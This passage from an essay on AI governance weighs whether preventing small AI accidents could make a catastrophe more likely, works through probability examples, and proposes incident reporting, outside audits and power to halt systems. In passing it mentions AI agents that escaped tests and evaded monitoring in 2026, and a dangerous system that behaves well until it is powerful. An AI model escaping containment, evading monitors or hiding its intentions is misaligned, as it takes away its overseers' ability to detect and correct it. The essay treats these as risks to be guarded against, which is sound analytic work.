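Even if all of that is true, it supports a handover that people can reverse. They can leave the system in charge if it governs well, with the same benefits as a permanent handover, and take power back if it governs badly. A permanent handover would be better only if people were likely to dismiss a good system by mistake and could be very sure beforehand that it was good. Some decisions may also need an accountable human, however well a machine would make them.

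### Whether preventing small accidents could make things worse

If small harms can build up to a catastrophe, preventing them should make everyone safer. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise the opposite possibility. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, set out their argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Humanity may need a lasting ban on research into dangerous AI in order to survive.
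2. People are unlikely to support a ban until they have seen AI do serious harm.
3. Work that prevents smaller accidents removes those warnings.
4. So it could make an existential catastrophe more likely.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent without a ban and 2 per cent with one. The chance of a ban is 30 per cent if small accidents happen, but only 5 per cent if engineers prevent them. The overall risk is then 7.6 per cent with the accidents and 9.6 per cent without them. But engineers who prevent small accidents also learn how to prevent large ones. If those lessons cut the risk without a ban from 10 per cent to 7, the overall risk with prevention falls to about 6.8 per cent, which makes prevention the better choice.

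The second premise is also less certain than it sounds. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that companies can present an accident as a fixable glitch, that a large enough accident may come too late to act on, and that a dangerous system might behave well until it was powerful, so there would be no warning. The escapes of AI agents in 2026 partly support these points, since experts disagreed about how to interpret them and no ban followed.

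The moral objection is stronger. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to greatly increase the chance of serious harm to bring about a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. If an official knew that a program would wrongly stop a woman's housing benefit, and left the fault in place so that the scandal would alarm voters, he would be using her eviction as publicity. She is owed protection from the fault no matter what other people might learn from her suffering.

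Cappelen and colleagues reply that they support neither causing accidents nor allowing them, in the sense of standing by when one ought to help. They want people to be ready to use an accident to bring about effective policy once it has happened, as campaigners for safer factories and aircraft have long done. This position is much more defensible, and it gives nobody a reason to stop preventing accidents.

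Sterri and Skjelbred's own alternative is open to the objection they raise. They would use the anger of workers who lose their jobs to AI to build support for a ban, and suggest that this might mean speeding up automation and opposing measures that soften its effects. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. They concede that this is ethically dubious, but argue that automation is normally a permissible way to harm people because nearly everyone gains in the long run. That argument may excuse a firm that buys a machine to save money, but it hardly excuses someone who opposes unemployment support because he wants the unemployed to be angry.

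Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the plan would work. Past unrest over automation mostly just delayed it, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Angry workers in one country also have little influence over AI policy in another. And AI becomes harder to remove as an economy uses it more widely, so rapid automation could make a ban unachievable.

### Measures that serve both aims

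An accident can serve as a warning even if it hurts no one. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system where American pilots can report mistakes and near misses, so airlines can learn from collisions that were avoided. The same approach to AI would let people prevent harm and still disclose how close it came. Three measures would help both benefit claimants and people who fear a catastrophe.

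| Measure | At a benefits agency | At an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Report wrongful suspensions, including those that staff catch in time, and warn other agencies that use the same software | Report agents that break out of tests or evade monitoring, even if they do no damage |
| Outside audit | Plant claims with known answers and check whom the system misjudges | Test models before release and check whether the company's monitors catch bad behaviour |
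| Real power to stop a system | Let a named official halt suspensions, with trained staff ready to take over | Let someone who doesn't answer to the sales department halt training or withdraw a model |

Kasirzadeh recommends combining many specialised monitors with central oversight of the most advanced AI. Each monitor would watch a particular sector and share what it found, much as financial regulators look for risks that could spread between banks. Some technical work also helps with both present harms and existential risk. Kasirzadeh notes that methods for explaining a model's decisions, first used to address social harms, developed into tools for studying the internal workings of advanced models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that the ethics and safety fields work separately on several of the same problems, including understanding how machines reason, and could work on them together.

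The power to stop a system matters most for gradual disempowerment, because it keeps the loss reversible, but it is of little use without a substitute for the system. If an agency has nobody else to process claims, switching off its program will stop everyone's payments, so officials will be reluctant to do it. The agency could keep its caseworkers in practice by having them decide a sample of claims alongside the software and investigating any disagreements.

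The aims still conflict in places. A claimant needs to know how a program reached its decision, but publishing a full account of how an AI agent escaped could help someone repeat the escape. A ban on training more powerful models might reduce the risk of extinction without fixing a crude formula like Robodebt's. Strict rules for benefits software would barely affect a laboratory training a dangerous model.

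People who care mainly about present harms and people who fear gradual disempowerment disagree most about systems that work well. The first group should welcome a program that makes very few mistakes and corrects them quickly. The second group would worry more about that program than about a bad one, because an agency that can rely on its program has little reason to keep its last caseworkers. Keeping them would cost money that could otherwise pay for faster appeals, so today's claimants would wait longer to protect people who may never need the protection.
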